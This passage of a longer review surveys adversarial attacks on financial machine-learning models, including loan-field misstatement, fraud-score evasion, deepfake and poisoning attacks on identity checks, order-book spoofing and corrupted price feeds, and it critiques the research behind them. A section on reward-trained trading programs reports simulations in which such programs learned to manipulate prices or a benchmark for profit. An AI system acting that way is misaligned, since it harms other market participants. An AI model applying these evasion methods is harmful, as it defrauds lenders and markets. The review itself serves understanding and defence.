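Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show in *FraudBench* that estimates of how much these limits reduce the danger depend heavily on how the test applies them. They attacked a neural network that predicts default on LendingClub loans. When they let the attack change anything and discarded the invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks survived in each run. When they corrected the instalment after every step of the attack and locked the fields a borrower cannot change, 2,832 attacks succeeded, from a test set of roughly 27,000 loans. The first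 result would have made the model look almost immune, but it was low because the attack was bad at producing valid records.

Locking the fields did not itself make the attack stronger. The attack changed about as many predictions with the instalment rule alone, but only 73% of those records obeyed all the rules, compared with 100% when the fields were also locked.

Locking had the opposite effect on a dataset of online payments, where it cut the number of valid attacks that succeeded in a typical run from about 94 to about four. Zeng, Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to the fields each model relies on. A borrower can influence much of what the loan model uses, but much of the evidence in the payment data comes from fields a thief cannot change.

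These counts overstate the threat to a lender because they include every prediction that changed, and some of the 2,832 may be good borrowers whom the attack made look risky. The test also assigns no cost to changing an input, and Zeng, Bi and colleagues call their limit on the size of changes a first stress test, not a model of what an attack costs.

Querying a lender repeatedly is also difficult, since each query is another loan application. The survey by Zeng and colleagues describes a 2023 study by Pandey and colleagues that first trained a network to pick out a small set of fields worth changing. Attacks limited to those fields needed about 75% fewer queries on two card-fraud datasets. If the original attack needed thousands of queries, the reduced number would still mean many loan applications.

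### A false entry or a real change

Applicants can honestly improve many of the fields they can also lie about. An applicant who earns £38,000 but reports £45,000 is attacking the model, because the false figure changes its input without changing the applicant's chance of repaying the loan. Getting a better job that pays £45,000 changes both, so reporting that salary is not an attack, although the model can receive identical inputs in the two cases.

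Other cases are harder to classify. A borrower might pay off a credit card with a one-month loan from a relative. The card balance is genuine and the application contains no lies, but the borrower owes as much as before. Whether this counts as deception depends on what the lender asked. As with a false entry, the borrower's score improves without any reduction in risk.

Experiments in this field keep the original label $y$ after changing $x$ to $x + \delta$, which assumes that a borrower who would have defaulted still defaults. This assumption is right when the change is a lie but may be wrong when the borrower's finances have really improved, so the measured damage applies to false entries and to actions that only improve appearances. A lender shouldn't simply make its model ignore every field an applicant can change, because the model would be harder to fool but would miss real improvements.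 Checking income against payslips or account data better separates real improvements from false ones, although it doesn't catch an applicant who borrows from a relative to look better off.

### Measured damage to credit models

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on nearly 400,000 loans. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

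All three models had an AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered applications. In a preliminary test, attacks that could change any field cut the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.78. The main gradient attacks could change only annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, and two measures of revolving credit such as card balances, and they cut the AUC only to between about 0.86 and 0.88. The simplest attack reduced the number of loans that logistic regression flagged as likely defaults from about 17,200 to 15,900.

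Even these restricted attacks allowed large misstatements. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, and the attacks could move it by up to 0.1. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values, but even if they had removed every income above $250,000, an attacker could have overstated income by $25,000.

Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. Models trained this way against gradient attacks reached an AUC of up to 0.98 on applications altered by the same kind of attack. They performed better on these than on unaltered ones, which is suspicious because an attack should not make defaults easier to predict. The simulated attacker probably knew who would default and altered those applications to look safer, so the models could identify defaulters by the alterations. Real applicants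 don't know for certain whether they will default, and some who repay also exaggerate their incomes. Training against gradient attacks gave only weak protection against random corruption of the fields.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports a larger effect from smaller changes. The attack moved standardised features by at most 0.05, less than half the move in the worked example, and cut a neural network's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and its accuracy from 81% to 74%. Taking ten small steps instead of one made almost no difference to the AUC. The paper presents both credit scoring and fraud detection as examples, but its figures come from credit data and it only outlines the extension to fraud.

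| Model | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.077 |
| After adversarial training | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.077 |

Adversarial training raised the model's AUC by 0.008 on both altered and unaltered data, and the attack lowered AUC by the same amount after training as before. These figures don't support Baviskar's conclusion that training recovered a substantial part of the performance lost to the attack. The improvement in calibration (how well predicted default rates match actual ones) was more convincing, with the average error under attack falling from about 8 percentage points to 3.

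The attack also raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. The attack changed the inputs but not which borrowers defaulted, so the rise can come only from the model's predictions and isn't additional money the lender would lose. An applicant who lies successfully lowers the predicted loss, because the model underestimates the loan's risk. The total rose instead, probably because the attack pushed good borrowers towards refusal as well as bad ones towards approval.

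### Does economic stress double the damage?

In a second paper, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) claims that attacks do about twice as much damage when the economy is under stress. Baviskar divided LendingClub loans from 2014 and 2015 into two groups using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. Loans made when the VIX was below 15 were "calm", and those made when it was above 20 were "stress". Each group had its own gradient-boosting model and a test set of 2,000 loans. The attack cut the AUC by 0.045 in the calm group and by 0.088 in the stress group, a ratio of 1.97.

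Baviskar's stress study cannot support the claim, mainly because both models had a perfect AUC of 1.0000 before the attack. Nobody can predict loan defaults perfectly on the day of the application. Baviskar attributes the score to how separable the sampled features are, but a more likely cause is that the data included something recorded after the loan was made, such as the amount repaid. If so, the experiment attacked a field that a real lender would not have when deciding whether to lend.

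The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of economic stress. Despite the stock market's volatility, the American economy grew in both years, and the default rates of the two groups were close, at 17.4% and 18.2%. Each group also had its own model, one trained on 166,000 loans and the other on 101,000, so the difference in damage could come from the models rather than the economy. The paper mentions multiple runs but gives no figures or confidence intervals for them.

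The attack is poorly suited to these models because a decision tree's output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Baviskar estimated the direction of each step by nudging every feature by 0.0001, which will often cross no threshold and so show no effect. The result then depends a good deal on where each model's thresholds happen to be. For this reason, Zeng, Bi and colleagues do not count gradient attacks on tree models as valid tests, and use black-box attacks instead.

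Other measures in the same paper worsened more in the calm group than in the stress group. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in the calm group and 38 in the stress group, and expected loss rose by 213% and 198%. The paper also reports that missed defaulters rose almost three times as much under stress, but in a test of this size that means about 15 extra loans compared with 5. At a stricter cutoff, the two groups were nearly equal.

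The paper also says the cutoff flags the riskiest 10% of loans, which would be 200 of the 2,000. About 348 loans in the calm group defaulted, so a model that flagged only 200 would miss at least 43% of them, which doesn't fit the 2.9% the paper reports. Attackers may well do more damage in a recession, when more people have a reason to lie, but this experiment gives no reason to think they do twice as much.

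### A few extra card payments

Some models take a cardholder's history as input, which is a sequence of transactions, each with a merchant type and an amount. Merchant types are categories, so an attacker can replace a grocer with a hotel but cannot make a small change from one towards the other. The model represents each merchant type as a list of numbers, so the attacker uses the gradient to find which way those numbers should move and then chooses a real merchant type in that direction.

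*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021), by Fursov and colleagues, found that a couple of generated transactions could fool a deep-learning model. According to the survey by Zeng and colleagues, attackers who didn't know the model's parameters succeeded more than 80% of the time by changing one or two records. Attackers who knew the parameters reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero.

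An accuracy near zero is much worse than guessing. It means the attacker can choose the answer for almost every customer.

Whether someone could do this at a bank depends on whether the attack edits old records or adds new ones. The bank or its processor holds the old records, so editing them would take a break-in or an insider. Adding a record can be as simple as buying something, and one method in the study appends transactions to the end of the sequence. Such a purchase is real, though meant to mislead. It costs money and stays on the account, and if the card is stolen, its owner may notice. The study also found that adversarial training helped, as did a separate model trained to recognise altered sequences.

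### Accounts that must still add up

Companies can also alter model inputs, on a much larger scale, because they write the accounts that investors and regulators feed into their models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) simulated false accounts for 402 American companies with confirmed histories of fraud. They worked with accountants and lawyers so that the altered accounts would balance. If the attack raised long-term debt, for example, total liabilities rose by the same amount.

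The simulated company's goals were higher earnings per share and a lower M-score, a widely used measure of how likely a company is to have manipulated its earnings. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight ratios, and a score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The goals conflict because inventing profit raises one of these ratios, the gap between profit and cash from operations divided by total assets, which has a weight of 4.679. If a company with $100 million of assets invents $1 million of profit without receiving any cash, this ratio rises by 0.01 and adds about 0.047 to the score.

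An ordinary gradient attack on earnings achieved both goals in only 9% to 13% of company-years, and an attack on the M-score did so in fewer than 5%. Raff and colleagues then designed an attack that, at each step, gives most weight to whichever goal is further behind. It achieved both in 49% of company-years when it could change each item by up to 5%, and in 66% when the limit was 20%. Raising the limit to 40% brought no further gain.

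An attack counted as successful if earnings rose and the M-score fell, by any amount. A fall in the M-score from −1.0 to −1.1 would count, although the new score would still point to manipulation. Raff and colleagues also report that earnings rose by as much as 200%, but they divide the change by the average absolute value of the old and new figures. On that scale 200% is the maximum, and a company reaches it whenever a loss of any size becomes a profit of any size. A company that tripled its earnings would score 100%.

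A second fraud score made the attack harder. Company accounts designed to beat only the M-score met all three goals (higher earnings and two lower fraud scores) in 27% to 37% of company-years. When the attack aimed at all three from the start, it met them in 43% to 63%. Regulators therefore gain more from using a score that companies don't know about than from adding another published one.

Raff and colleagues consider the traditional ratios fairly resistant, since attacks on deep-learning models often succeed much more than two-thirds of the time. They attribute this resistance to the small number of inputs, which fits the $\varepsilon m n$ argument. The simulation covers only the published accounts, but a real company would also have to get the false figures past its auditors.

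### Synthetic faces and cloned voices

Before a bank can score a new customer, it has to establish who the customer is. Banks call these identity checks "know your customer", or KYC. In a typical online check, the applicant photographs an identity document and records a short video. One model compares the two faces. It turns each face into a list of numbers, $g(\cdot)$, and accepts the match if the lists are close enough:

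$$\|g(\text{video}) - g(\text{document})\| < \tau$$

Another model performs a liveness test, which checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. Voice checks on telephone lines similarly compare the caller's voice with a stored recording.

A video identity check lacks most of the limits that protect a loan form. The applicant supplies the whole video and can change any part of it. A fake face can look very different from the attacker's own, as long as it falls within the distance $\tau$ of the victim's photograph and looks live. If the attacker has also forged the document, they control both sides of the comparison, and even a perfect match is no evidence of identity. The bank then depends on checking the document against records the applicant did not supply.

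Besides deepfakes, the survey by Zeng and colleagues lists poisoning as a way to defeat these checks. An attacker adds authentication images containing a trigger to the training data.

Repeated attempts matter more in identity checks than in credit scoring. If a fake passes the face comparison 90% of the time and the liveness test 10% of the time, and the two results are independent, it passes both in 9% of attempts. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.91^{10}$, or about 61%. A success rate per attempt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the bank allows and whether it links them. The rate also measures only how often a fake fools the software. It doesn't cover criminals who use a fake voice or video to persuade an employee or a customer to send money, which can succeed without any model making a mistake.

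## Misleading price-prediction models through orders and data feeds

A price model takes in data from a market that thousands of traders share, so an attacker has to change either the market itself or the copy of its data that a firm receives. The attacker can change the market by placing orders on the exchange, where every trader sees them, anyone can trade against them, and the exchange knows who sent them. To change the copy, the attacker can corrupt a data feed. The false prices then reach only that feed's subscribers, nobody can trade at them, and a subscriber with a second feed can see that the two disagree.

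Attacks through orders and through data feeds both face a timing problem. An attack on a credit model starts from a finished application, but a live price series isn't finished until the model uses it, and by then it is too late to calculate a change. Researchers get around this with a universal perturbation, a single alteration computed in advance that misleads a model on many later inputs. Two teams tried this on share prices, one through orders and the other through a data feed. Both released their results in 2020 and published them in 2021.

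### Orders that shift an average

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models for three shares on the Nasdaq exchange: Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model took in 60 seconds of the order book and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers reduced the book to one number every hundredth of a second, the size-weighted average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices:

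$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{20} s_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a price and $s_i$ is the number of shares waiting at it. Suppose traders are bidding for 1,000 shares at \$9.00 and offering 1,000 at \$9.02. The average price, weighted by shares, is \$9.010. If someone offers another 500 shares at \$9.02, an order worth \$4,510, the average rises to (9,000 + 13,530)/2,500, or \$9.012, without any trade taking place.

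The average has gone up even though the new order is an order to sell, which many traders would take as a sign that the price may fall. The imbalance between buyers and sellers, another common signal, has dropped from 0 to −0.2. The same order can so raise one model's forecast and lower another's, and an attacker who guesses wrongly about a rival's inputs may get the opposite of the intended forecast. Goldblum and colleagues also use this average as the price to predict, so a "rise" in their data can happen without any change in the prices at which shares trade.

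The simulated attacker can add only whole numbers of shares at the ten best prices on each side of the order book. The simulation inserts these orders into a recorded order book, carries them forward from one snapshot to the next, and treats them as filled once anyone trades at their price. The attacker can calculate how each order affects the model's error, so the attack adjusts all the orders in small steps, much as projected gradient descent adjusts a loan application. It stops when the model makes a wrong prediction or when the orders would need more than \$100,000 of capital.

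| Share | Model | Accuracy | Change with random orders | Change with chosen orders | Average capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 points | −18.00 points | \$26,808 |
| Ford | Plain neural network | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | \$24,055 |
| Ford | Recurrent network | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | \$10,340 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | \$53,805 |
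| Nvidia | Plain neural network | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | \$49,556 |
| Nvidia | Recurrent network | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | \$5,327 |

The random orders had a budget of more than \$2 million. On Ford, they lowered the plain neural network's accuracy by 3.44 points, while about \$24,000 of chosen orders lowered it by 29.34 points and made four in five of its correct predictions wrong. The chosen orders made up 0.4% of the shares in the order book.

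The attacker needs capital to place the orders, but the value of their cash and shares changed by less than \$1 on average, because few orders executed and prices rose about as often as they fell. This average excludes trading fees, and a single attempt can lose much more. If other traders filled \$24,000 of buy orders and the price then dropped by 0.5%, the attacker would lose \$120.

No real trader could run this version of the attack, because it requires knowing the model's parameters, the correct answer, and the whole minute of data before placing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues call that scenario "entirely unrealistic" and use it to test how stable the models are.

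The models were also only slightly more accurate than chance before the attack. A random guess among three roughly equal outcomes is right 33.33% of the time, and the best Ford model was right 36.56% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues point out that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points, so low accuracy alone doesn't make the test irrelevant. But most of the correct predictions the attack changed were probably right by luck, and when a model has so little evidence for its forecasts, a small change to its input may be enough to change them.

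The attack nearly failed on Nvidia. An Nvidia share cost about \$180 at the time, compared with \$9 for Ford, and Nvidia had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume. The \$4,510 that covers 500 Ford shares covers only 25 Nvidia shares. The attacker can't add a fraction of a share, so the average can move only in large steps, and rounding ruins the small adjustments the attack depends on.

### An attack computed in advance

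For the universal attack, Goldblum and colleagues dropped all three unrealistic assumptions. They used past trading data to compute a single sequence of orders $a$ that pushes a model towards a chosen forecast $y_t$:

$$\min_{a} \sum_i \ell\big(f(\text{SWA}(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_t\big) + \gamma\, T(\delta_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one minute of the recorded book, $\delta_i$ is what the orders add to it, and $T$ penalises orders that are large compared with the rest of the book. The sequence specifies each order's distance from the best price rather than a dollar amount, so the attacker can reuse it as the price moves. The researchers then applied the sequence to later trading days and to models they had not used to compute it.

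They counted a success when a correct forecast other than $y_t$ changed to $y_t$. On Ford, with orders making up about 1% of the book, the success rates were:

| Model under attack | Attack built on the linear model | Attack built on the plain neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Plain neural network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent network | 31.2% | 40.5% |

An attack usually works less well when transferred to another model. Here, the attack built on the plain neural network worked slightly better on the recurrent one, which had looked the most robust against the white-box attack. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that the recurrent network's gradients guided the white-box attack poorly, making the network seem safer than it was. A white-box result therefore puts an upper limit on what outsiders can do only if the white-box attack is a good one.

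Even at a 40% success rate, the attack usually fails, and every attempt puts live orders in the market. Smaller orders reduce the exposure without losing much of the effect. In one example, an attack with no penalty on order size fooled a model on 157 of 341 inputs, and its orders made up 3.8% of the book. With the penalty, the attack fooled the model on 123 inputs with orders that made up 0.9%. Both versions created a temporary peak or dip in the average, which the model predicted would reverse. Goldblum and colleagues note that this resembles spoofing by human traders.

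The simulation leaves out other traders' reactions. In a real market, they might trade against the attacker's orders or move their own, which could strengthen or cancel the false signal. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of historical tests in general, because recorded data cannot show how others would have responded to an added order.

### How the order book reaches the model

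Many order-book models take individual prices and sizes as input instead of an average, and the layout of this list can itself create a weakness. *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021), a J.P. Morgan study, compared the usual layout with two alternatives.

The usual layout lists the best price, the second-best price and so on, and skips prices with no orders. Suppose a model takes in the three best offers: 300 shares at \$10.02, 200 at \$10.04 and 500 at \$10.05. If someone then offers a single share at \$10.03, that share takes second place, the 200 shares move to third and the 500 shares drop out of the model's input, so one share changes two of the three entries.

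One alternative gives every price a fixed place, including prices at which no shares are offered. The sizes from \$10.02 to \$10.05 are then 300, 0, 200 and 500, and the extra share only changes the 0 to a 1. The other alternative adds up all the shares offered at or below each price, which gives 300, 300, 500 and 1,000 before the extra share and 300, 301, 501 and 1,001 after it.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of small extra orders on price-prediction models, using ten days of trading in five shares on the Helsinki exchange. They filled empty price levels with orders of the smallest allowed size and left the best prices unchanged. When they added orders to both sides of the book, the accuracy of DeepLOB, a neural network designed for the usual order-book layout, fell from 77.3% to 51.4%. (The paper's text gives 47.5% for what appears to be the same test.) A different network using the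 cumulative layout was 78.8% accurate with and without the extra orders.

This is strong evidence that the usual layout is fragile, but weaker evidence that the others are safe. The orders were tiny and followed a fixed rule rather than being chosen to produce a particular forecast. A large order still changes the fixed-place layout by its full size. Wu and colleagues did not search for orders that would mislead these models too, and an attacker might find some.

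Developers can also train a model on corrupted order books so that it learns to tolerate them. *StochLOB* (2026) does this with random changes, including occasional very large ones, but warns that they may not prepare a model for real stress, when changes tend to push in one direction and affect several price levels together. Random corruption teaches the model to cope with large changes but doesn't cover all the directions they may take. Such training therefore offers limited protection against an attacker, who would choose the direction deliberately. The large gap between random and chosen orders on Ford illustrates this difference.

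The position of an order also affects how far it moves a forecast. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a small network on bitcoin and ether orders from the Coinbase exchange to predict the price one second ahead. An order's contribution to the network's inputs depends on its size $v$, its age $t$ and its distance $\delta$ from the middle of the market:

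$$v \, e^{-\beta t} \, e^{-\eta \delta}$$

The researchers used several values of $\beta$ and $\eta$ so that the network could learn how quickly an order's influence fades. They then inserted imaginary orders and recorded how the forecast changed. Larger orders and orders closer to the best price generally moved it further. But an order close to the best price is also more likely to execute, which would leave the attacker with an unwanted position. Bitcoin orders also moved the ether forecast, much more clearly than ether orders moved the bitcoin forecast.

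Fabre and Challet estimate that 31% of large orders could have been used for spoofing, based on the gain from a misleading order and the risk that it executes. Honest orders can have the same size and position, so the share that were actually spoofing may be lower. The network also learned from what usually follows an order, and traders may place real orders because they already expect the price to move. An order from someone with no such information might therefore affect the price less than the network forecasts. The average effects for each combination of size and distance come from only ten sampled moments. The paper's abstract dates the orders to 2024, but its data section dates them to 2022.

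### False prices in a data feed

An attacker who controls a data feed can alter the prices a model receives without placing orders that other traders might fill. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) consider three such attackers: a hacker who intercepts the data on its way to one trading program, a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has broken into a broker's systems. The first affects one firm, while the other two can affect every customer who takes prices from the broker.

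The target models took in 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether a share would be higher or lower five minutes later. The researchers computed the attack from 120 samples covering three trading days in January 2018, then tested it on the following six weeks. The attack changed prices by about 0.02%, and the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average.

Such a small change can work because the models take differences between prices as input. Suppose a share's average price is \$141.00 over five minutes and \$140.98 over the next five, so the input shows a small fall. Adding 3.6 cents, the typical change for the cheapest group of shares in the study, raises the second average to \$141.016, and the input now shows a rise. The added 3.6 cents is tiny compared with the share price but larger than the 2-cent fall.

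The 92% should be compared with about 50%, because half the test cases were real rises. For cheap, medium-priced and expensive shares alike, the models predicted a rise in about half of cases before the attack, and the attack turned between 79% and 88% of the predicted falls into predicted rises.

Random changes of the same size altered 16% to 18% of forecasts, but in both directions, so the number of predicted rises barely changed. The models were therefore very sensitive to small errors even without an attacker. The same could be true of the Ford models, because Goldblum and colleagues report only the net effect of random orders on accuracy.

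The attack generally weakened over the weeks. It was least effective between 2 and 8 February 2018, when the market dropped sharply and a false rise was harder to produce. An attacker would probably have to recompute the changes periodically, especially after a shock.

Nehemya and colleagues also built the attack on one network and used it on two others. On IBM and Apple data, the other two networks predicted a rise in 93% to 95% of cases, about as often as the network the attack was built on. The networks had different structures but shared their training data and the code that turned prices into inputs. The researchers think the shared code explains the result. This kind of transfer is a realistic risk for traders who download the same open-source program, but the experiment is much weaker evidence of a risk to a firm that prepares its own data.

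Attacks transferred far less well between models in an experiment on readings from electricity transformers. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that standard attacks built on one forecasting model raised the squared error of three others by only 4% to 6% on average. The two results are not directly comparable, because a change that barely affects a numerical forecast may flip a rise-or-fall forecast. Still, the high transfer rates on share prices may be largely due to the similarity of those models.

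Nehemya and colleagues scored separate 25-minute samples, which also avoids a difficulty of live feeds. In live use, the model makes a new forecast each minute from 24 old prices and one new one. If the trading program stores the prices it receives, they shift by one position each minute, so an attack designed for 25 particular positions no longer lines up. An attacker who sent the whole history again with new alterations would give the same minute two different prices, which a simple check would reveal.

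Neither of the two 2021 experiments traded live or measured an attacker's profit. To profit, an attacker would have to hold a position that gains from the victim's trades, and those trades would have to move the market by more than the attacker's costs. The models fooled by the feed were right 66% to 68% of the time on untouched data, much further above chance than Goldblum and colleagues consider typical of profitable models. Nehemya and colleagues did not test whether trading on those forecasts would have made money, so it isn't clear that a real firm would have used them.

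### Detecting a false feed

Nehemya and colleagues tried three defences. They gave the defender a large advantage by revealing the exact alteration and not letting the attacker change it. They first trained two detectors to recognise altered data. One compared each sample with its nearest neighbours and failed. The other, a neural network, caught more of the altered samples but also flagged many genuine ones. Both became less accurate as the weeks passed.

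False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in this test, where one sample in ten was altered. Suppose a detector catches 80% of altered samples and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If one sample in ten is altered, 47% of its alarms are correct. If one in a thousand is altered, fewer than 1% are correct, and a firm that stopped trading at every alarm would almost always be reacting to genuine data.

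The second defence was adversarial training. When altered samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the model predicted a rise about 70% of the time under attack, down from more than 90%. Its accuracy on genuine prices also fell, from almost 70% to slightly below 60%. Random guessing would score 50% on both measures, so much of the apparent protection may come from the model having learned less about prices. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that retraining is unsuitable for this task.

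The third suggested defense is to buy prices from several brokers and discard any that disagree. This works because a feed attack's main weakness is that it changes only one copy of the market data. Buying several feeds costs more, and a fast trader will see some differences even without an attack because feeds arrive at slightly different times. The defense does not protect against orders an attacker places on the exchange, since those appear correctly in every feed.

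Comparing sources is even easier for models that use daily prices. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project, attacked N-HiTS, a forecasting neural network newer than those in the 2021 experiments. The model was trained on the daily share prices of 360 large American companies and forecast 20 days ahead from the previous 100 days. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could change each past price by up to 2% of the share's median price.

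The ordinary gradient-sign attack made the forecasts less accurate but hardly affected their slope. Luszczynski therefore designed attacks to change the slope, because a false upward trend is more useful to someone selling a share than a forecast that is merely wrong. One attack doubled the average slope between the first and last forecast, from about 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, while raising the forecasts' average error only from \$2.15 to \$2.26.

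The slope may be steeper partly because the forecasts follow the altered prices. On a \$100 share, lowering the first forecast by \$2 and raising the last by \$2 would add 2 cents a day to the slope over the 200 days that Luszczynski measured, even if the model had no special weakness.

A detector trained to recognise the altered price series was right 52% of the time for one attack and 56% for another, where guessing would score 50%. With only 72 companies in the test set, neither result is clearly different from guessing. A trader could do much better by checking the prices against another source, since past closing prices are public.

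### Trading programs that learn by reward

The models discussed so far only make forecasts. A program trained by reinforcement learning can decide when to buy and sell, because it learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an adversary to trade in the same simulated market as three such programs, one from an industrial partner. Unlike the recorded order books used in earlier tests, the simulated market responds to new orders.

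The adversary reduced the three programs' profits by 139%, 94% and 86% on average. A 139% reduction turns a \$100 profit into a \$39 loss. These figures do not measure what the attacker earned.

The adversary did not know the victims' parameters, but it could see each decision. Ataiefard and Hemmati say that many trading platforms make such decisions public. On an exchange where orders are anonymous, an attacker would first have to work out which orders came from the victim. Training also rewarded the adversary for changing the probabilities the victim gave to its possible actions. No exchange publishes those probabilities, so in practice the attacker would need something close to a working copy of the victim's program.

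Developers have used a similar contest as a defence, mainly for market makers, which are traders that continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. *Robust Market Making* (2025) credits Spooner and Savani with the first use of this method for market making. The market maker and an adversary train together, and one gains what the other loses:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{b, A, k} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{return of strategy } \pi\big]$$

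At the start of each simulated session, the adversary chooses the price drift $b$ and two numbers, $A$ and $k$, that determine how often other traders accept the market maker's offers. These values stay fixed throughout the session, so the market maker learns to survive bad market conditions but never faces an opponent that places deceptive orders and reacts to its behaviour.

*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) warns that giving the adversary more freedom can make training concentrate on a few harmful conditions, and that the changing opponent can make learning less stable for the market maker. A program trained against only a few kinds of attack might still be vulnerable to others.

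A learning program could also become the attacker without anyone intending it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines whether such programs find manipulative strategies simply because they are profitable, and identifies the way trades move prices as one possible source of profit. Suppose a trade of $n$ shares permanently moves the price by $\sqrt{n}$ dollars, and each trade executes at the new price. Starting from \$100, someone who buys nine shares one at a time pays \$101, \$102, and so on up to \$109, for a total of \$945. Selling all nine at once lowers the price by only \$3, to \$106, and brings in \$954, for a profit of \$9.

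The \$9 profit comes entirely from the difference between how much small and large trades move the price. If the price moved by \$1 per share in both directions, the sale would bring in only \$900. Such profits are harder to make in real markets, because the effect of a trade fades and other traders respond, but a program in a simulated market will exploit such a pricing rule if the simulation contains it.

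*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 simulation by Shearer and colleagues in which a program trained only to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. The review also describes a 2020 simulation by Wang and Wellman, which suggests that detection may help. In that simulation, a spoofer could adapt its orders to escape increasingly refined detectors, but the adapted orders were less effective at misleading other traders.

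## Trading against a predictable algorithm

The 2021 attacks on price models needed a copy of the target, a similar model, or control of a data feed. A trader who has watched a rival's program react to ordinary orders may need none of these. If the program always reacts the same way to a certain kind of trade, the trader can provoke the reaction and then trade at the resulting price.

Suppose a market maker's program offers shares at NOK 50.00 and bids NOK 49.70. After every purchase, regardless of size, it raises both prices by NOK 0.10. A trader buys 1,000 shares at NOK 50.00. Selling them back immediately would lose NOK 200, because the bid is now NOK 49.80. Instead, the trader makes nine more purchases of ten shares each, at prices rising from NOK 50.10 to NOK 50.90. The bid is now NOK 50.70. If the program will buy all 1,090 shares at that price, the trader receives NOK 55,263 for shares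 that cost NOK 54,545, a profit of NOK 718.

The nine small purchases used about 8% of the money but caused nine-tenths of the price rise. The trick is riskier in a heavily traded share. Another seller may sell at the raised bid first and push it back down, leaving the trader with 1,000 shares bought for more than anyone will now pay.

### The Timber Hill case

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately found a weakness of this kind in the pricing program of Timber Hill, an American market maker owned by Interactive Brokers. TradeWinds reported that the program treated large and small trades alike. The men could drive up the program's price by buying progressively smaller lots of lightly traded shares, then sell to it at a profit. They made about $50,000 on three companies listed in Oslo. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo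 and manipulating prices* dates the trading to between November 2007 and March 2008.

The rule was easy to work out. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" and added, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

In 2010 a court convicted both men of market manipulation. Veiby received a 120-day suspended sentence and a NOK 165,000 fine, and Larsen 90 days and NOK 105,000. According to a Finextra report at the time, Veiby's lawyer agreed that his client had worked out how the program would react but denied that this was manipulation. The men won their appeal. Prosecutors then took the case to the Supreme Court, which cleared them in 2012, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* adds that two expert witnesses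 had described the trading as common market practice.

Press accounts of the case describe a simple pricing rule and mention no machine learning. The weakness also suggests a fixed rule, since a program that learned from its losses would have had months to pick up the pattern of small purchases followed by a large sale. Such a program might have stopped the two men sooner, but they could also have exploited it by influencing what it learned.

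### Where anticipation ends and manipulation begins

Anticipating another trader's orders is usually legal, for example when a fund always buys at the end of the month. A broker who buys ahead of a client's unpublished order breaks the law by misusing confidential information, regardless of how predictable the client was.

Spoofing is a much clearer case of manipulation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans it in American futures markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Market makers cancel most of their orders as prices move, so a cancellation proves little by itself, and prosecutors have to show what the trader intended when placing the order. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept after Brexit, also covers orders that give or are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price,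 so regulators in both places can start from an order's effect.

The Norwegian trades fall between these cases. Larsen and Veiby paid for every share they bought and carried the risk that the price would fall before they sold, so their orders were not false in the way a spoofer's are. But buying ten shares at a time at rising prices made sense only because of how the program would respond. The acquittal shows that provoking an algorithm with real trades is not always a crime, though a court in another country could reasonably call the resulting price artificial.

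### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

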